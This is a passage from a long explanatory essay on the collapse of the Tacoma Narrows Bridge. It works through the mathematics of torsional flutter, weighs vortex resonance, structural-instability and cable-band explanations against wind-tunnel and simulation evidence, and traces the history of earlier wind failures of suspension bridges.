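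Larsen's model gives about the right critical speed, but Green and Unruh found that it failed at higher speeds. Wind-tunnel measurements made soon after the collapse showed negative damping that increased roughly in proportion to wind speed above the threshold, which the model did not reproduce. Green and Unruh let the vortex grow while the windward edge was rising, and added a broader region of low pressure behind the girder. The revised model matches the measurements well, but this is weaker support than it seems, because they chose the relative strength of the vortex and the low-pressure region from their own simulations and adjusted the overall scale to fit the data.

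### The onset of torsional flutter

An engineer can calculate when torsional flutter begins without tracking any vortices, given a measurement of the total moment (twisting force) that the air exerts on the moving deck. Take one metre of the span and let it twist through an angle θ. With primes again marking rates of change in time, its equation of motion is

I·θ″ + 2Iζω·θ′ + Iω²·θ = M

Here I is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to start or stop the rotation, and M is the moment from the air. The term with θ′ represents the structure's own damping, and the term with θ its stiffness against twisting.

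Scanlan's formula for M has a term for each way the deck can move. The one proportional to the speed of twisting is

M = ½ρU²B² · K·A₂* · (Bθ′/U), with K = Bω/U

The coefficient A₂* is a flutter derivative, a number that engineers measure on a model of the deck and that relates the air force to a given motion. The leading factor ½ρU²B² is the familiar wind pressure multiplied by the square of the width, and Bθ′/U compares the speed of the twisting with the speed of the wind. After substituting for K, the wind speeds cancel:

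M = ½ρB⁴ω · A₂* · θ′

Wind speed still matters, because A₂* itself changes with the reduced wind speed. Moving M to the left side of the equation of motion gives a single damping term:

(2Iζω − ½ρB⁴ω·A₂*) · θ′

The total damping is zero when the two parts in the brackets are equal. Dividing both by ω and rearranging gives the condition for onset:

A₂* = 4Iζ/(ρB⁴)

With this sign convention, the air pushes in the direction of the twist and adds energy when A₂* is positive, and resists the twist when A₂* is negative. Some papers use a different sign or leading factor, so a published value of A₂* is valid only with the formula it came with.

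Song and colleagues' figures for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge make it possible to estimate I. The deck had a mass of 7,198 kilograms per metre, spread over a width of 12 metres, and each of the two cables added 981 kilograms per metre at the edges. A uniform strip contributes its mass times a third of the half-width squared, and each cable its mass times the half-width squared:

I = 7,198 × 6²/3 + 2 × 981 × 6² ≈ 157,000 kg·m² per metre

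With an assumed damping ratio of 0.5%, the condition becomes

A₂* = 4 × 157,000 × 0.005/(1.225 × 12⁴) = 3,140/25,400 ≈ 0.12

Starossek and Starossek (2021), in *Flutter analysis methods for bridges stabilized with eccentric wings*, express the same condition in different symbols. They calculated a larger moment of inertia from the design drawings, 202,400 kg·m² per metre, and used a damping ratio of 0.54%. With these values, onset occurs at A₂* ≈ 0.18.

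They also report measurements on a simplified model of the deck, which they twisted back and forth by 8 degrees in a water tunnel. The results below come from converting those measurements to A₂* and combining them with the values they give for the bridge and a twisting frequency of 0.233 cycles per second.

| Wind speed | U/(fB) | A₂* | Total damping ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 m/s | 3.3 | −0.21 | +1.2% |
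| 10.3 m/s | 3.7 | −0.08 | +0.8% |
| 11.5 m/s | 4.2 | 0.07 | +0.3% |
| 13.2 m/s | 4.8 | 0.21 | −0.1% |
| 15.4 m/s | 5.5 | 0.33 | −0.5% |
| 18.4 m/s | 6.7 | 0.53 | −1.1% |

At low speeds the wind makes the deck steadier than it would be in still air. A₂* changes sign at a reduced wind speed of about 4, in agreement with Larsen's model and with Song and colleagues' simulation, which put the threshold between 3.56 and 4. Neither included structural damping. When Starossek and Starossek include it, they find that flutter begins at 12.8 metres per second (29 mph).

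The disagreement over the bridge's properties has little effect on this result, because A₂* rises steeply with wind speed. Lowering the required value from 0.18 to 0.12 moves the onset only from 12.8 to about 12.2 metres per second. For the same reason, doubling the structure's damping would have raised the onset only to just under 16 metres per second, below the 18.8 measured on the day of the collapse.

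Starossek and Starossek acknowledge that their calculated threshold of 29 mph is well below the wind speed at which the bridge began to twist, and note that other calculations agree with theirs. Any account of the collapse therefore has to explain why the deck did not twist in earlier winds above 29 mph.

Observers can also look for a difference in how resonance and flutter respond to wind speed, as the last column of the table suggests. A structure in resonance moves most at one wind speed and less on either side of it. In flutter, the damping becomes steadily more negative as the wind rises past the onset speed. Olson and colleagues quote the physicist Bernard Feldman, who found no resonance peak when he compared the size of Tacoma's twisting motion with wind speed.

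### How quickly the twisting grows

When the total damping ratio ζ is negative, each swing is larger than the last by a constant factor of e^(2π|ζ|). At a total of −1%, close to the value in the table for 41 mph, the twist grows by 6.5% per cycle and doubles every 11 cycles.

Suppose that the deck starts with a twist of 1 degree. The number of cycles it needs to reach 45 degrees is

ln(45)/(2π × 0.01) ≈ 61

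At 0.2 cycles per second each cycle takes five seconds, so the whole process takes about five minutes.

A resonant force, by contrast, adds a fixed amount to the twist in each cycle. A force that added 0.065 degrees per cycle, the same as the flutter adds at the start, would take nearly an hour to twist the deck to 45 degrees, even with no damping. With a damping ratio of 0.5%, the twist would never get much beyond 2 degrees.

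Exponential growth cannot last. Another 61 cycles at the same rate would multiply the twist by 45 again, to about 2,000 degrees, or more than five full turns, but the Tacoma deck never tilted much beyond 45 degrees in an hour of twisting. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, a short course note that derives the same exponential law, mentions only "compensating influences" that slow the growth.

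The formula for M assumes that the air moment is proportional to the speed of twisting, and Scanlan warns that for blunt decks this is an approximation that works for small motions. At a tilt of 30 or 40 degrees, the deck presents a different shape to the wind and the vortices follow different paths. The cables and hangers pull at different angles, which changes the stiffness. The joints slip and the concrete cracks, so both absorb more energy than they do in small vibrations. As the energy gained per cycle and the energy lost approach each other, the twisting levels off at a size that the linear theory cannot predict.

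The twist can also grow faster than in the example if the wind strengthens, or start at a larger angle if a sudden jolt twists the deck. From 10 degrees, the same negative damping takes the twist to 45 degrees in about two minutes.

### An instability of structure and air together

Suppose an engineer sets the deck twisting in still air and finds that every vibration dies away. A colleague clamps a model of the same deck in a wind tunnel and finds a steady push and some weak vortex shedding, all well within the deck's strength. Both sets of results can be accurate and complete without showing that the deck will flutter. Flutter appears only when the deck is free to move in the wind, because it depends on how the deck's motion and the airflow affect each other.

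The formula for onset also depends on both the structure and the airflow. I, ζ and the natural frequency are properties of the structure that an engineer can find without any wind, while A₂* comes from the air flowing around a moving shape. The engineer needs all of them to calculate the deck's critical wind speed. Scanlan likewise described both the Tacoma deck's shape, which readily produced a vortex at the leading edge, and its low stiffness in torsion, which allowed it to twist.

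A designer can change the critical wind speed by altering either the structure or the flow around it. Raising the twisting frequency alone raises the critical speed in the same proportion, but doubling the frequency takes four times the stiffness. Starossek and Starossek calculate that a streamlined deck with the mass, stiffness and frequencies of the Tacoma deck would flutter at 37.5 metres per second (84 mph), nearly three times the speed for the blunt deck. The streamlined deck would bend and twist together, as a wing does when it flutters.

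This comparison also shows that a theory of flutter can mislead if it describes the wrong kind of flutter. In the late 1940s Friedrich Bleich, a professor at Columbia University, analysed the Tacoma motion with the theory of thin wings, which Scanlan considers a clear misapplication. Starossek and Starossek's figure for the streamlined deck comes from the same theory. An engineer who applied it to the real deck would have concluded that the bridge was safe from flutter at 42 mph by a factor of two.

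Some mathematicians dispute how much the air contributes. *The role of aerodynamic forces in a mathematical model for suspension bridges* (2014) presents a model in which large vertical oscillations suddenly pass part of their energy to a twisting mode. In this model, the instability arises within the structure, and the amplitude at which it begins does not depend on the aerodynamic forces, though something must still cause the large vertical oscillations.

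Song and colleagues took their structural equations from this line of work and added air forces, so their simulation allows a fairly direct comparison. Without wind, the vertical motion in the relevant mode needed 82.1 million joules before it turned into twisting. With wind, twisting took over when the vertical motion had about a hundredth of that energy. When they switched off the air forces partway through, both motions stopped growing and continued at a constant size, as they should in a model with no structural damping. When they prevented the deck from moving vertically, the twisting still grew, only slightly more slowly.

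The simulation used artificially viscous air to keep the computation manageable, so its exact numbers should be treated with some caution, but the comparison does not depend on them. Energy may well transfer within the structure at large enough amplitudes, but the simulated deck began to twist long before it reached them, and without any vertical motion to supply the energy.

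## What destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge

Twisting broke the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, and the wind supplied the energy. Engineers and mathematicians agree on this, but they disagree about how the energy got into the twisting and why the twisting began only on the morning of 7 November 1940, after the bridge had stood in the wind for four months. Three explanations have had serious support: resonance with the vortices that a stationary deck sheds, torsional flutter, and an instability within the structure that turns large vertical waves into twisting.

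### What an explanation has to fit

Until about 10 a.m. the deck rose and fell 36 to 38 times a minute (0.60 to 0.63 Hz), in waves measuring 3 feet from crest to trough. The wind near the east end had reached 42 mph. Then the deck began to twist in two halves, at roughly a third of the earlier frequency.

Kenneth Arkin, chairman of the Toll Bridge Authority, was measuring the waves through a surveyor's telescope when his targets at mid-span slid out of view. Green and Unruh, in *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, quote his statement that the middle of the span seemed to blow north about half the roadway's width and return "in a spiral motion". According to Arioli and Gazzola (2015), in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges*, Farquharson told the federal board that nine or ten waves "had shifted almost instantly to two".

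Published figures for the twisting frequency run from 0.18 to 0.23 Hz. Most of this spread arises because the frequency fell between counts. Observers counted 14 cycles a minute (0.23 Hz) soon after the twisting began and 12 a minute (0.20 Hz) later, a plausible drop for a structure that was cracking and working loose. The figure of 0.18 Hz, or about 11 cycles a minute, is harder to account for. Song and colleagues credit the 1941 report with 0.23 Hz in their introduction but with 0.18 Hz where they compare it with their simulated value of 0.19 Hz, and they do not explain the difference.

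Eldridge testified that the motion that morning was considerably smaller than on many earlier occasions. A good explanation therefore has to account for why the deck twisted during these smaller waves when it had survived larger ones without twisting.

### Resonance with shed vortices

Many textbooks attribute the collapse to resonance. Song and colleagues quote the 2016 edition of Frank White's *Fluid Mechanics*, which attributes it to vortex shedding in resonance with the bridge's natural twisting. This can be checked with the Strouhal relation, which gives a shedding frequency of 0.111 × 18.8 / 2.4 ≈ 0.87 Hz for a stationary deck in a 42 mph (18.8 m/s) wind.

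| | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Vortices from a stationary deck at 42 mph | 0.87 Hz (about 1 Hz in some sources) |
| Vertical waves, recorded | 0.60–0.63 Hz |
| Vertical waves, simulated by Song and colleagues | 0.78 Hz |
| Twisting, recorded | 0.20–0.23 Hz (0.18 Hz in one account) |
| Twisting, simulated by Song and colleagues | 0.19 Hz |

The bridge shed vortices at more than four times the frequency of its twisting, too fast to drive it. K. Y. Billah and Robert Scanlan made this argument in a 1991 paper that criticised physics textbooks by name, and they put the shedding frequency at about 1 Hz. Lock-in, in which a vibrating structure takes over the timing of the vortices, cannot easily explain the twisting either, because it would have to hold at more than four times the wind speed at which the two frequencies match. Vortex shedding also doesn't fit the effect of wind speed. The frequencies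 match at about 10 mph, but in Song and colleagues' simulation the twist stayed small at 13 and 18 mph and grew without limit at 20 and 40 mph.

Vortex shedding fits the vertical waves much better, though not exactly. Arioli and Gazzola calculated the bridge's natural frequencies for small vertical waves in eight, nine and ten segments as 0.58, 0.67 and 0.76 Hz. Song and colleagues' simulated deck locked in to the ten-segment mode, but the recorded frequency of 37 waves a minute, or about 0.62 Hz, lies between those for eight and nine segments. Song and colleagues suggest that the 1940 measurements were uncertain, but an observer counting for a minute is unlikely to have missed ten waves. The real deck more probably vibrated in a neighbouring mode, which lock-in allows.

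The waves seen that summer are harder to explain. STRUCTURE cites an observation from the 1941 report of 48-inch waves at 16 cycles a minute, in a wind of only 3 to 4 mph. That frequency equals Arioli and Gazzola's figure for waves in four segments on the bridge. But in such a light wind a stationary deck would shed vortices only four or five times a minute, and the wind would need to reach 13 mph to match the waves. Either the wind at the deck was stronger than the instrument recorded, or the vertical motion had another cause as well. Green and Unruh mention one possible cause, from experiments by Kubo and colleagues, in which a regular row of vortices forms along the surface of the moving deck and their spacing determines the mode.

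### The evidence for torsional flutter

The 1941 report includes results from wind tunnel tests on models made straight after the collapse. The wind damped the twisting of an H-shaped section model at low speeds and amplified it at high speeds, with the change at a reduced wind speed U/(fB) of 4. A section model represents a slice of the deck, with no main cables to change shape and no waves running along it, so the growth of its twisting must come from the air flowing around the moving H-shape.

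Later work by different methods gave nearly the same value for the onset. Song and colleagues list 4 (Matsumoto and colleagues, 1992), 3.55 (Scanlan, 1999), 3.6 to 4 (Allan Larsen, 2000), 4 (Szabó and colleagues, 2020) and 3.5 to 4.4 (Hu, Zhao and Ge, 2022). The exception is one of the board's own tests, in which a 1:234 scale model of the entire bridge gave no reasonable critical speed. The model's girders would have been about a centimetre deep, and at that size friction and small construction errors could easily have hidden the effect.

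On the day of the collapse, with a twisting frequency of 0.2 Hz and a deck 12 metres wide, the reduced wind speed was

18.8 / (0.2 × 12) ≈ 7.8

or nearly twice the onset value.

Billah and Scanlan concluded from the frequencies and from Scanlan's wind-tunnel measurements that the twisting was self-excited. Larsen agreed, but objected that they had not linked any pattern of vortices to the change from positive to negative damping. He made that link with a model of vortices drifting across the deck. In his simulations, replacing the solid girders with perforated ones raised the critical wind speed severalfold. Similarly, engineers consulted for WSDOT's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* believe that Eldridge's original design, with open trusses 25 feet deep, would have survived the wind of 7 November.

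One piece of evidence is a few frames of the film in which dust from the breaking concrete roadway traces a large vortex moving across the deck. Green and Unruh report that the vortex first appears as the deck passes through the level position, and that it has broken up and left the leeward edge by the time the deck reaches its greatest tilt. The vortex therefore crossed the middle of the deck in less than one cycle, as it must to add energy to the twisting. They could not compare its speed with the wind's because the wind speed at that moment is unknown.

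Green and Unruh also made a simulated deck twist back and forth in winds of 4 to 30 metres per second and calculated how much energy the air gave it. The resulting damping was similar to that measured in 1941, with errors they estimated to be as high as 30 to 50 per cent at some speeds.

These results establish that the air would add energy to a twisting motion of moderate size, but they are much less informative about a tiny one. Green and Unruh found that the force from the air grew in proportion to the twist between 0.1 and 0.25 radians (roughly 6 to 14 degrees). Below 0.1 radians, random fluctuations in the flow swamped the signal. The mathematician P. J. McKenna similarly objected that Billah and Scanlan had explained small torsional oscillations, which nobody saw, but not the observed sudden change from large vertical waves to violent twisting.

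### An instability within the structure

McKenna's own explanation, from 1999, relied on the fact that a bridge stops behaving like an ordinary spring when it moves a long way. In an early version, the hangers on one side go slack when that edge of the deck rises too far, and the edge then falls freely until the hangers catch it. Such a system can respond to the same regular push with either a small oscillation or a very large one, and a gust can knock it from one to the other. Green and Unruh reproduced such a jump in a simplified equation. They grant that it would explain why the twisting started abruptly, without the wind having to push at exactly the bridge's natural frequency.

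Green and Unruh still reject McKenna's theory. McKenna assumed a regular twisting force without giving a physical source for it. Farquharson, who walked out on the deck during the twisting, reported that the hangers were not slack. Arioli and Gazzola read the 1941 report as saying that the hangers did slacken, but only after the large twisting had begun. On either reading, slack hangers cannot have started it. McKenna later dropped the slack hangers and relied only on the geometry of large angles, but Green and Unruh expect the jump to be small in that version. They also ask why other suspension bridges, which have the same kinds of nonlinearity, remain steady in stronger winds.

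Gazzola (2013), in *Nonlinearity in oscillating bridges*, broadened McKenna's case. He argued that engineers should stop using Hooke's law, which makes force proportional to displacement, for bridges that move a long way, and he cited McKenna's doubt that the law could hold for a bridge moving 10 metres every 4 seconds. That doubt is reasonable for a deck moving that much, but the edges of the Tacoma deck moved on that scale only after the twisting had grown to its full size, so the objection has little bearing on how the twisting started. Gazzola also noted that he could not find the 1941 report and took its contents from later writers.

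Arioli and Gazzola's model needs neither slack hangers nor an outside force. They removed the wind and the damping, gave the bridge a steady vertical vibration in one mode, added a minute twist and calculated whether the twist would grow. In its simplest form the equation for the twist is

θ″ + a(t)·θ = 0

where a(t) measures the stiffness against twisting. Vertical waves stretch and reshape the cables, so this stiffness rises and falls in time with the waves. A child on a swing exploits a similar effect by standing and squatting at the right moments, which makes the swing go higher without a push from anyone. If the waves are small, a(t) hardly varies and the twist stays minute. If they are large enough, the twist feeds on their energy.

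The thresholds for the modes closest to those of 7 November are as follows.

| Segments in the vertical wave | Energy at the threshold | Crest to trough at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.8 million joules (MJ) | 4.6 m |
| 9 | 87.1 MJ | 3.8 m |
| 10 | 82.1 MJ | 3.3 m |

This theory has two attractive features. Waves in two or three segments have to reach 10 and 6.5 metres before they produce twisting, so the bridge could tolerate larger waves in its slow modes than in its fast ones, much as Eldridge's testimony requires. Above the threshold the twisting also grows very fast. In the ten-segment mode at 100 MJ, it grows by about 25 per cent a second, which would take a twist of 1 degree to 45 degrees in 17 seconds. (The table of growth rates in the paper gives this energy as 10 MJ, but the rates agree with the thresholds only if the unit is tens of megajoules.)

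The recorded waves were far too small, however. Arioli and Gazzola write that the deck was oscillating by about 4 metres on the day of the collapse, and they point to the film and the 1941 report. STRUCTURE gives Farquharson's observation as 3 feet from crest to trough, or 0.9 metres. The energy of a standing wave is

E = ¼ · m · L · (2πfA)²

where m is the mass per metre, L the length of the span, f the frequency and A half the height from crest to trough. With 9,160 kilograms per metre for the deck and cables, a span of 853 metres, a frequency of 0.62 Hz and A = 0.46 metres, this comes to about 6 MJ. The threshold for ten segments is more than thirteen times as high.

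The section models in the wind tunnel twisted without cables or vertical waves, which is a further difficulty for a purely structural account. Arioli and Gazzola's account does include the wind, which builds up the vertical waves that the structure then converts into twisting. They say the next step for research is to study structural and aerodynamic effects together.

### The simulation of 2022

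Earlier experimenters and programmers had usually set the deck moving themselves and observed the airflow. Song and colleagues instead started with a stationary deck in a uniform side wind of 18 metres per second (40 mph) and let the motion develop.

The simulation divided the air around the full length of the span into 13.4 billion grid points and ran as up to 160,000 parallel processes. It represented the deck as 2,048 rigid slices that could rise, fall and tilt, linked by a later version of Arioli and Gazzola's equations for the cables and deck. At every step, it calculated the force of the air on each slice, moved the slices and worked out the new flow around them.

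Song and colleagues give times in units of the girder's depth divided by the wind speed, and each unit equals 0.13 seconds on the real bridge. By that conversion, vertical waves took hold after about 33 seconds. At about 73 seconds twisting overtook them, with the two halves of the deck turning in opposite directions on either side of a node at mid-span, and by 100 seconds the deck was tilting steeply. The researchers had not prescribed the modes, the frequencies or the change from waves to twisting.

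They then calculated how much work the air did on each motion. The work done by the lift nearly equalled the energy in the vertical motion, and the work done by the twisting moment nearly equalled the energy in the twisting. If the vertical waves had passed much energy to the twisting through the cables, these pairs would not have matched.

In the simulation, the twisting began to grow rapidly when the vertical motion held 0.846 MJ of energy. The waves recorded on the real bridge held about 6 MJ, more than the simulated bridge needed but far less than the 82.1 MJ the structural theory requires.

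Song and colleagues varied the main run to help separate the causes. When they removed the wind after about 53 seconds, the twist never exceeded 3.6 degrees. The run in which the deck twisted without any vertical motion counts most against a purely structural explanation, because the structure had no vertical energy to convert into twisting. When they prevented twisting instead, the vertical waves grew and levelled off but did not turn into flutter.

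When they tried slower winds, the twist still grew exponentially at 9 metres per second but stayed below 1 degree at 8. Their onset range of 3.56 to 4 comes from these two speeds.

The simulation's Reynolds number, which compares the inertia of the air with its viscosity, was 10,000. The real bridge's was about 3.06 million, so the simulated air was in effect about 300 times as viscous as real air. Song and colleagues argue that this has little effect on the large forces, because the flow breaks away at the girder's sharp edge at either value. The simulation's agreement with wind-tunnel measurements of the onset supports their argument. The equations also contain no structural damping, so the simulated twisting probably grew too fast.

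The timing is a more serious mismatch. The simulated deck went from rest to violent twisting in under two minutes, but the real one vibrated vertically for hours that morning before it twisted. The simulation is strong evidence that a 40 mph wind was enough to cause flutter, which makes it harder to explain why the real deck didn't twist sooner.

### Four months without twisting

The onset speed U = 4fB is 9.6 metres per second (21 mph) at a twisting frequency of 0.20 Hz and 25 mph at 0.23 Hz. Starossek and Starossek's calculation with structural damping gives 29 mph. The wind had already reached 38 mph at 7:30 on the morning of the collapse. WSDOT's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* records that a high wind snapped one of the cables holding down the side spans six days earlier, and WSDOT also mentions autumn storms of more than 50 mph, but the deck did not twist in any of them.

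A slow build-up cannot explain the delay. Starossek and Starossek's measurements imply a total damping ratio of about −0.8 per cent at 38 mph. At that rate, a twist of a hundredth of a degree, far too small to see, would grow to 45 degrees in about 160 cycles, or 12 minutes. The deck should have been twisting violently before 8 a.m., so something must have prevented it for another two hours.

#### The cable band

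The part usually blamed is the cable band, the clamp that held the diagonal ties at mid-span to the north cable. The federal board thought it "reasonably certain" that this band was the first part to fail, and believed its slip probably started the twisting. Workers who inspected the wreck found more than 350 broken wires in the north cable where the band had come loose, and the board saw no other visible damage to the cables.

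The ties might have helped by stiffening the deck when its two halves twist in opposite directions. In this motion, the north edge sinks on one side of mid-span and rises on the other. The sinking half of the north cable needs more length, so the cable shifts lengthwise towards it. The south edge moves in reverse, so the south cable shifts the opposite way. Ties that fix both cables to the deck at mid-span resist these opposite movements. When one band slips, much of the resistance disappears.

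Greater stiffness raises the twisting frequency and, with it, the critical wind speed. To move the onset above 50 mph, the ties would have had to raise the frequency from 0.20 Hz to about 0.47 Hz, which takes more than five times the stiffness. Ties that almost blocked the motion could conceivably have done this. *Sudden lateral asymmetry and torsional oscillations in the original Tacoma suspension bridge* includes this idea in a mathematical model of the cables, hangers, span and ties. Its starting point is that the bridge was stable against twisting until the tie loosened and that the twisting began just afterwards.

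WSDOT describes the effect of the slip somewhat differently. The two halves of the north cable were equal in length until the band slipped, and the resulting imbalance passed quickly to the thin girders. This would explain a sudden jolt, and it fits well with Arkin's account of the mid-span lurching north.

Several facts count against giving the band the whole credit for the earlier calm:

- **The date of the ties.** If they went in before the opening, as Fuller and colleagues report, they could have protected the bridge all along. If they went in only in October, as WSDOT has it, they cannot explain the absence of twisting in the summer, unless the summer winds were too weak or came from the wrong direction.
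- **Other ways of twisting.** A twist in three segments does not shift the cables lengthwise at mid-span, so the ties would hardly resist it. Its natural frequency should be about one and a half times that of the twist in two halves, which puts its onset at very roughly 30 to 35 mph. Nobody saw the bridge twist in this way either, even in the storms of more than 50 mph.
- **The order of events.** In STRUCTURE's narrative the deck was already twisting when the north tie failed, and the failure made the twisting more violent. Twisting puts a heavy load on the ties, so the slip could have been its result.

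The timing of the growth does not settle the last point. At 42 mph, flutter multiplies a twist by about 30 to 50 in four minutes. To reach the 45-degree tilt that WSDOT reports at the end of that time, the deck had to start from a twist of only 1 or 2 degrees. That would move the edge of the deck by 4 to 8 inches, which is easy to miss among waves 3 feet high. Flutter could therefore have been under way before anybody noticed, and the growth afterwards would still have taken about four minutes. But Arkin and Farquharson both described a change that took moments, which is more consistent with a jolt.

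#### Wind direction and the size of the first twist

The wind on 7 November blew straight against the side of the deck. Roughly speaking, only this sideways component of the wind drives flutter, and a 50 mph wind blowing 60 degrees from the perpendicular has a sideways component of 25 mph. The direction of the earlier storms therefore matters as much as their speed. But wind direction cannot explain why the deck went through two and a half hours of strong wind before it began to twist, unless the wind changed direction that morning.

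Another possibility is that flutter on this deck needed a push to start. Friction in the joints might absorb the energy of a very small twist but not that of a larger one. The deck would then stay steady in a strong wind until something twisted it by a few degrees, which the slip of the band could plausibly have done. The wind-tunnel evidence is weakest for these small twists. In Song and colleagues' simulation, the twist grew from almost nothing, which is some evidence against the idea, but the simulation had no structural friction and so could not test the idea properly.

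Scanlan took a similar position in 1978, writing that the bridge withstood hours of buffeting until "some fortuitous condition" started it twisting. Flutter explains why the twisting grew, but Scanlan left open what set it off. It is less fair to take his words, as Arioli and Gazzola do, as an admission that aerodynamics has no satisfactory explanation.

### What the 1941 board concluded

The federal board explained the two motions separately. It thought wind turbulence probably caused the vertical waves, and saw "no convincing evidence" that aerodynamic instability had caused them. It observed that the twisting tends to grow in stronger winds once something has started it. The board thought the underlying cause of both motions was the bridge's extraordinary flexibility and small capacity to absorb dynamic forces.

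Later writers summarise the board's findings differently. WSDOT gives the general finding as the "random action of turbulent wind", which matches the board's account of the vertical waves. Green and Unruh credit the board with recognising negative damping, which matches its remark about the twisting and the wind tunnel tests behind that remark. Arioli and Gazzola, citing a later book, write that von Kármán blamed shed vortices for amplifying the twist. Farquharson continued his own tests and wrote of an "intense resonant oscillation", which helps to explain how resonance got into the textbooks. Engineers often use "resonance" for any large vibration at a natural frequency, whatever drives it.

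WSDOT's modern explanation also slips when it describes torsional flutter as a state in which the wind no longer causes the forces on the bridge because the deck's motion produces them. The motion controls the timing of the forces, but all the energy still comes from the wind. When Song and colleagues switched the wind off, the oscillations stopped growing.

The board doubted that any additional ties or stays could have made up for such a flexible structure. It found the evidence inconclusive about the effect on vertical waves of the curved deflectors that the state was about to order. It also found some evidence that streamlining would have made the deck less stable against twisting.

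### What remains in dispute

Most engineers accept torsional flutter as the cause of the twisting, and the tunnel tests, the film and the 2022 simulation all support it. Few specialists now defend resonance with ordinary vortex shedding, because the shedding frequency is too far from the twisting frequency. The structural theorists have shown that a suspension bridge can turn vertical waves into twisting without aerodynamic forces, but the waves recorded at Tacoma had less than a tenth of the energy needed for this.

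The cause of the vertical waves is less certain. Lock-in with shed vortices is the best explanation for the waves on the morning of the collapse, but it does not easily fit the large waves that observers reported in very light winds. The trigger for the twisting is also unresolved. The slip of the cable band is the strongest candidate, but nobody has firmly established whether the band slipped before the twisting began.

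The answer would make little difference to a designer. The calculated onset of flutter, 21 to 29 mph, is far below the wind speeds that a bridge in the Narrows had to withstand, and mid-span ties that could slip were a poor safeguard. Even if the band had held on 7 November, the deck would still have been liable to flutter the next time something gave way in a strong wind.

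## Who already knew that wind could do this

A profession's accepted theory can leave out a phenomenon for four reasons. Nobody may have discovered it, or another profession may know it well. Engineers may have known about it once and forgotten, or they may know that it happens but judge that it does not apply to the structure they are designing. The first case calls for research, the second for consulting the other profession, the third for studying the history of the field, and the fourth for re-examining why the structure was considered exempt.

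At Tacoma, the answer also depends on which fact we mean. Someone could know that wind can wreck a suspension bridge without knowing that a steady wind can add energy to an oscillation. Knowing the wind speed at which a particular blunt deck begins to twist takes much more than knowing either of those facts.

### The wrecks of the nineteenth century

In August 1817 John Smith built a footbridge with a span of 260 feet over the River Tweed at Dryburgh in Scotland. A storm blew it down the following January. Smith had held up the deck with straight stays instead of hanging it from a curved cable. According to *Scottish Bridges*, by the bridge-design blogger Happy Pontist (2010), early authorities, including Navier, blamed the collapse on that choice. Stayed bridges then became rare until the later twentieth century. The profession had learned a lesson about how to arrange cables, but it did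 not make bridges hung from curved cables any safer.

Navier recognized that wind was a danger, and wrote in his report on British suspension bridges that only observation and experience could teach engineers to assess and prevent the accidents it might cause. Berchio, Ferrero and Gazzola (2015) quote the remark in *Structural Instability of Nonlinear Plates Modelling Suspension Bridges* and describe later collapses. The 1823 Brighton Chain Pier collapsed in 1836, and an observer named Reid published a sketch of its deck twisting. The Wheeling bridge over the Ohio River fell in a windstorm in 1854, five years after it opened. One account of its last minutes describes "a determined twist along the entire span", with about half the floor nearly upside down.

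That could almost be a description of Tacoma, and Berchio and colleagues conclude that the same instability occurred in several bridges. The resemblance is good evidence that wind could twist a suspended deck, but weaker evidence about the mechanism, because oscillations with different causes can look alike, and a sketch and a paragraph of description give neither a wind speed nor a frequency.

Storms destroyed or seriously damaged ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889, seven in Europe and three in the United States, by WSDOT's count. The last to fall was the Niagara-Clifton Bridge, in 1889. The historian David Billington notes that wind damaged even Telford's Menai Bridge, one of the best, though the bridge, with a main span of 580 feet, never collapsed completely.

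Designers responded to these failures. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, used stiffer decks, more cables and extra stays, and *Suspension Bridges* attributes his success to thinking about how a bridge might fail rather than to better calculations. A reader's letter in American Scientist's *Errors Bridge Centuries* (2009) points out that his son Washington added diagonal stays to the rebuilt Wheeling bridge in 1870 to restrain its movement in the wind. In 1894 the War Department asked a Board of Officers of the Engineer Corps how long a suspension bridge could practicably be, and the board's instructions listed oscillations as well as wind pressure. In 1938 the reviewers of the Tacoma design considered only how far the wind would push the deck sideways.

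Engineers knew about the hazard, but only qualitatively. According to Old Structures (2021), an engineering blog from New York, nineteenth-century designers knew that rhythmic sway could bring a bridge down but could not calculate how much of a remedy was enough. Adding weight helped, though not always sufficiently. Roebling worked around this by applying every remedy generously.

### Forgotten, or explained away

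In March 1941 J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering at Columbia University, published a history of wind failures in *Engineering News-Record*. He wrote that Tacoma's motion seemed new and strange to modern engineers, but that such troubles "had simply been forgotten". WSDOT largely agrees, and quotes Billington's remark that suspension bridge engineers of the time showed "almost no recognition that wind created vertical movement at all". The Niagara-Clifton Bridge fell fifty-one years before Tacoma Narrows, a gap longer than most careers. *Aerodynamic stability of bridges* (1950), a thesis from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, criticizes designers for having allowed for horizontal wind pressure for years while overlooking lift and overturning.

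But the profession had not quite forgotten the early collapses. According to the same WSDOT history, the leading designers of the 1930s attributed them to heavy traffic and poor workmanship. Frank Griggs (2022), an engineer who restores historic bridges, reprints the federal board's remark about "much lighter and shorter" bridges, which also implies that the profession remembered the old wrecks and thought them irrelevant to large modern bridges.

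The board's wording deserves some suspicion, because its members had reasons to be kind to their profession and a mistaken judgement is easier to admit than ignorance of one's own field. "It was not realized" is also vaguer than "we considered it and rejected it". The long extract that STRUCTURE prints from the reviewers' report of August 1938 does not mention the old wrecks. The exemption was probably more a habit of thought than a decision. Wind had destroyed light bridges, modern bridges were heavy, and deflection theory explained why a heavy bridge was stiff.

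In *Modern Suspension Bridges*, Drew credits Roebling with first recognising how much a bridge's own weight contributes to its stiffness. Roebling combined weight with trusses and stays, but the designers of the 1930s used his point about weight as a reason to leave out most of the trusses and stays.

The exemption also relied on the wrong measure of size. A bridge's total weight does not affect whether it flutters, and its length matters only through the twisting frequency. Longer spans usually twist more slowly, so extra length tends to lower the wind speed at which flutter begins. Tacoma Narrows was enormous, but each foot of it was light, and its length did not protect it.

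### What aircraft engineers knew

When Moisseiff drew up his design in 1938, aircraft and electrical engineers had already published theories of self-excited oscillation in wind. Aircraft designers had struggled with flutter since the First World War, when bracing wires, wings and tails shook in flight. Scanlan traces the theory that followed. R. A. Frazer and W. J. Duncan published a British government report on wing flutter in 1928, and in the United States Theodore Theodorsen published his theory of the air forces on an oscillating wing in 1935. By the later 1930s aircraft engineers had a firm mathematical account of how a thin wing takes energy from a steady flow. Electrical engineers had Den Hartog's 1932 explanation of galloping power lines.

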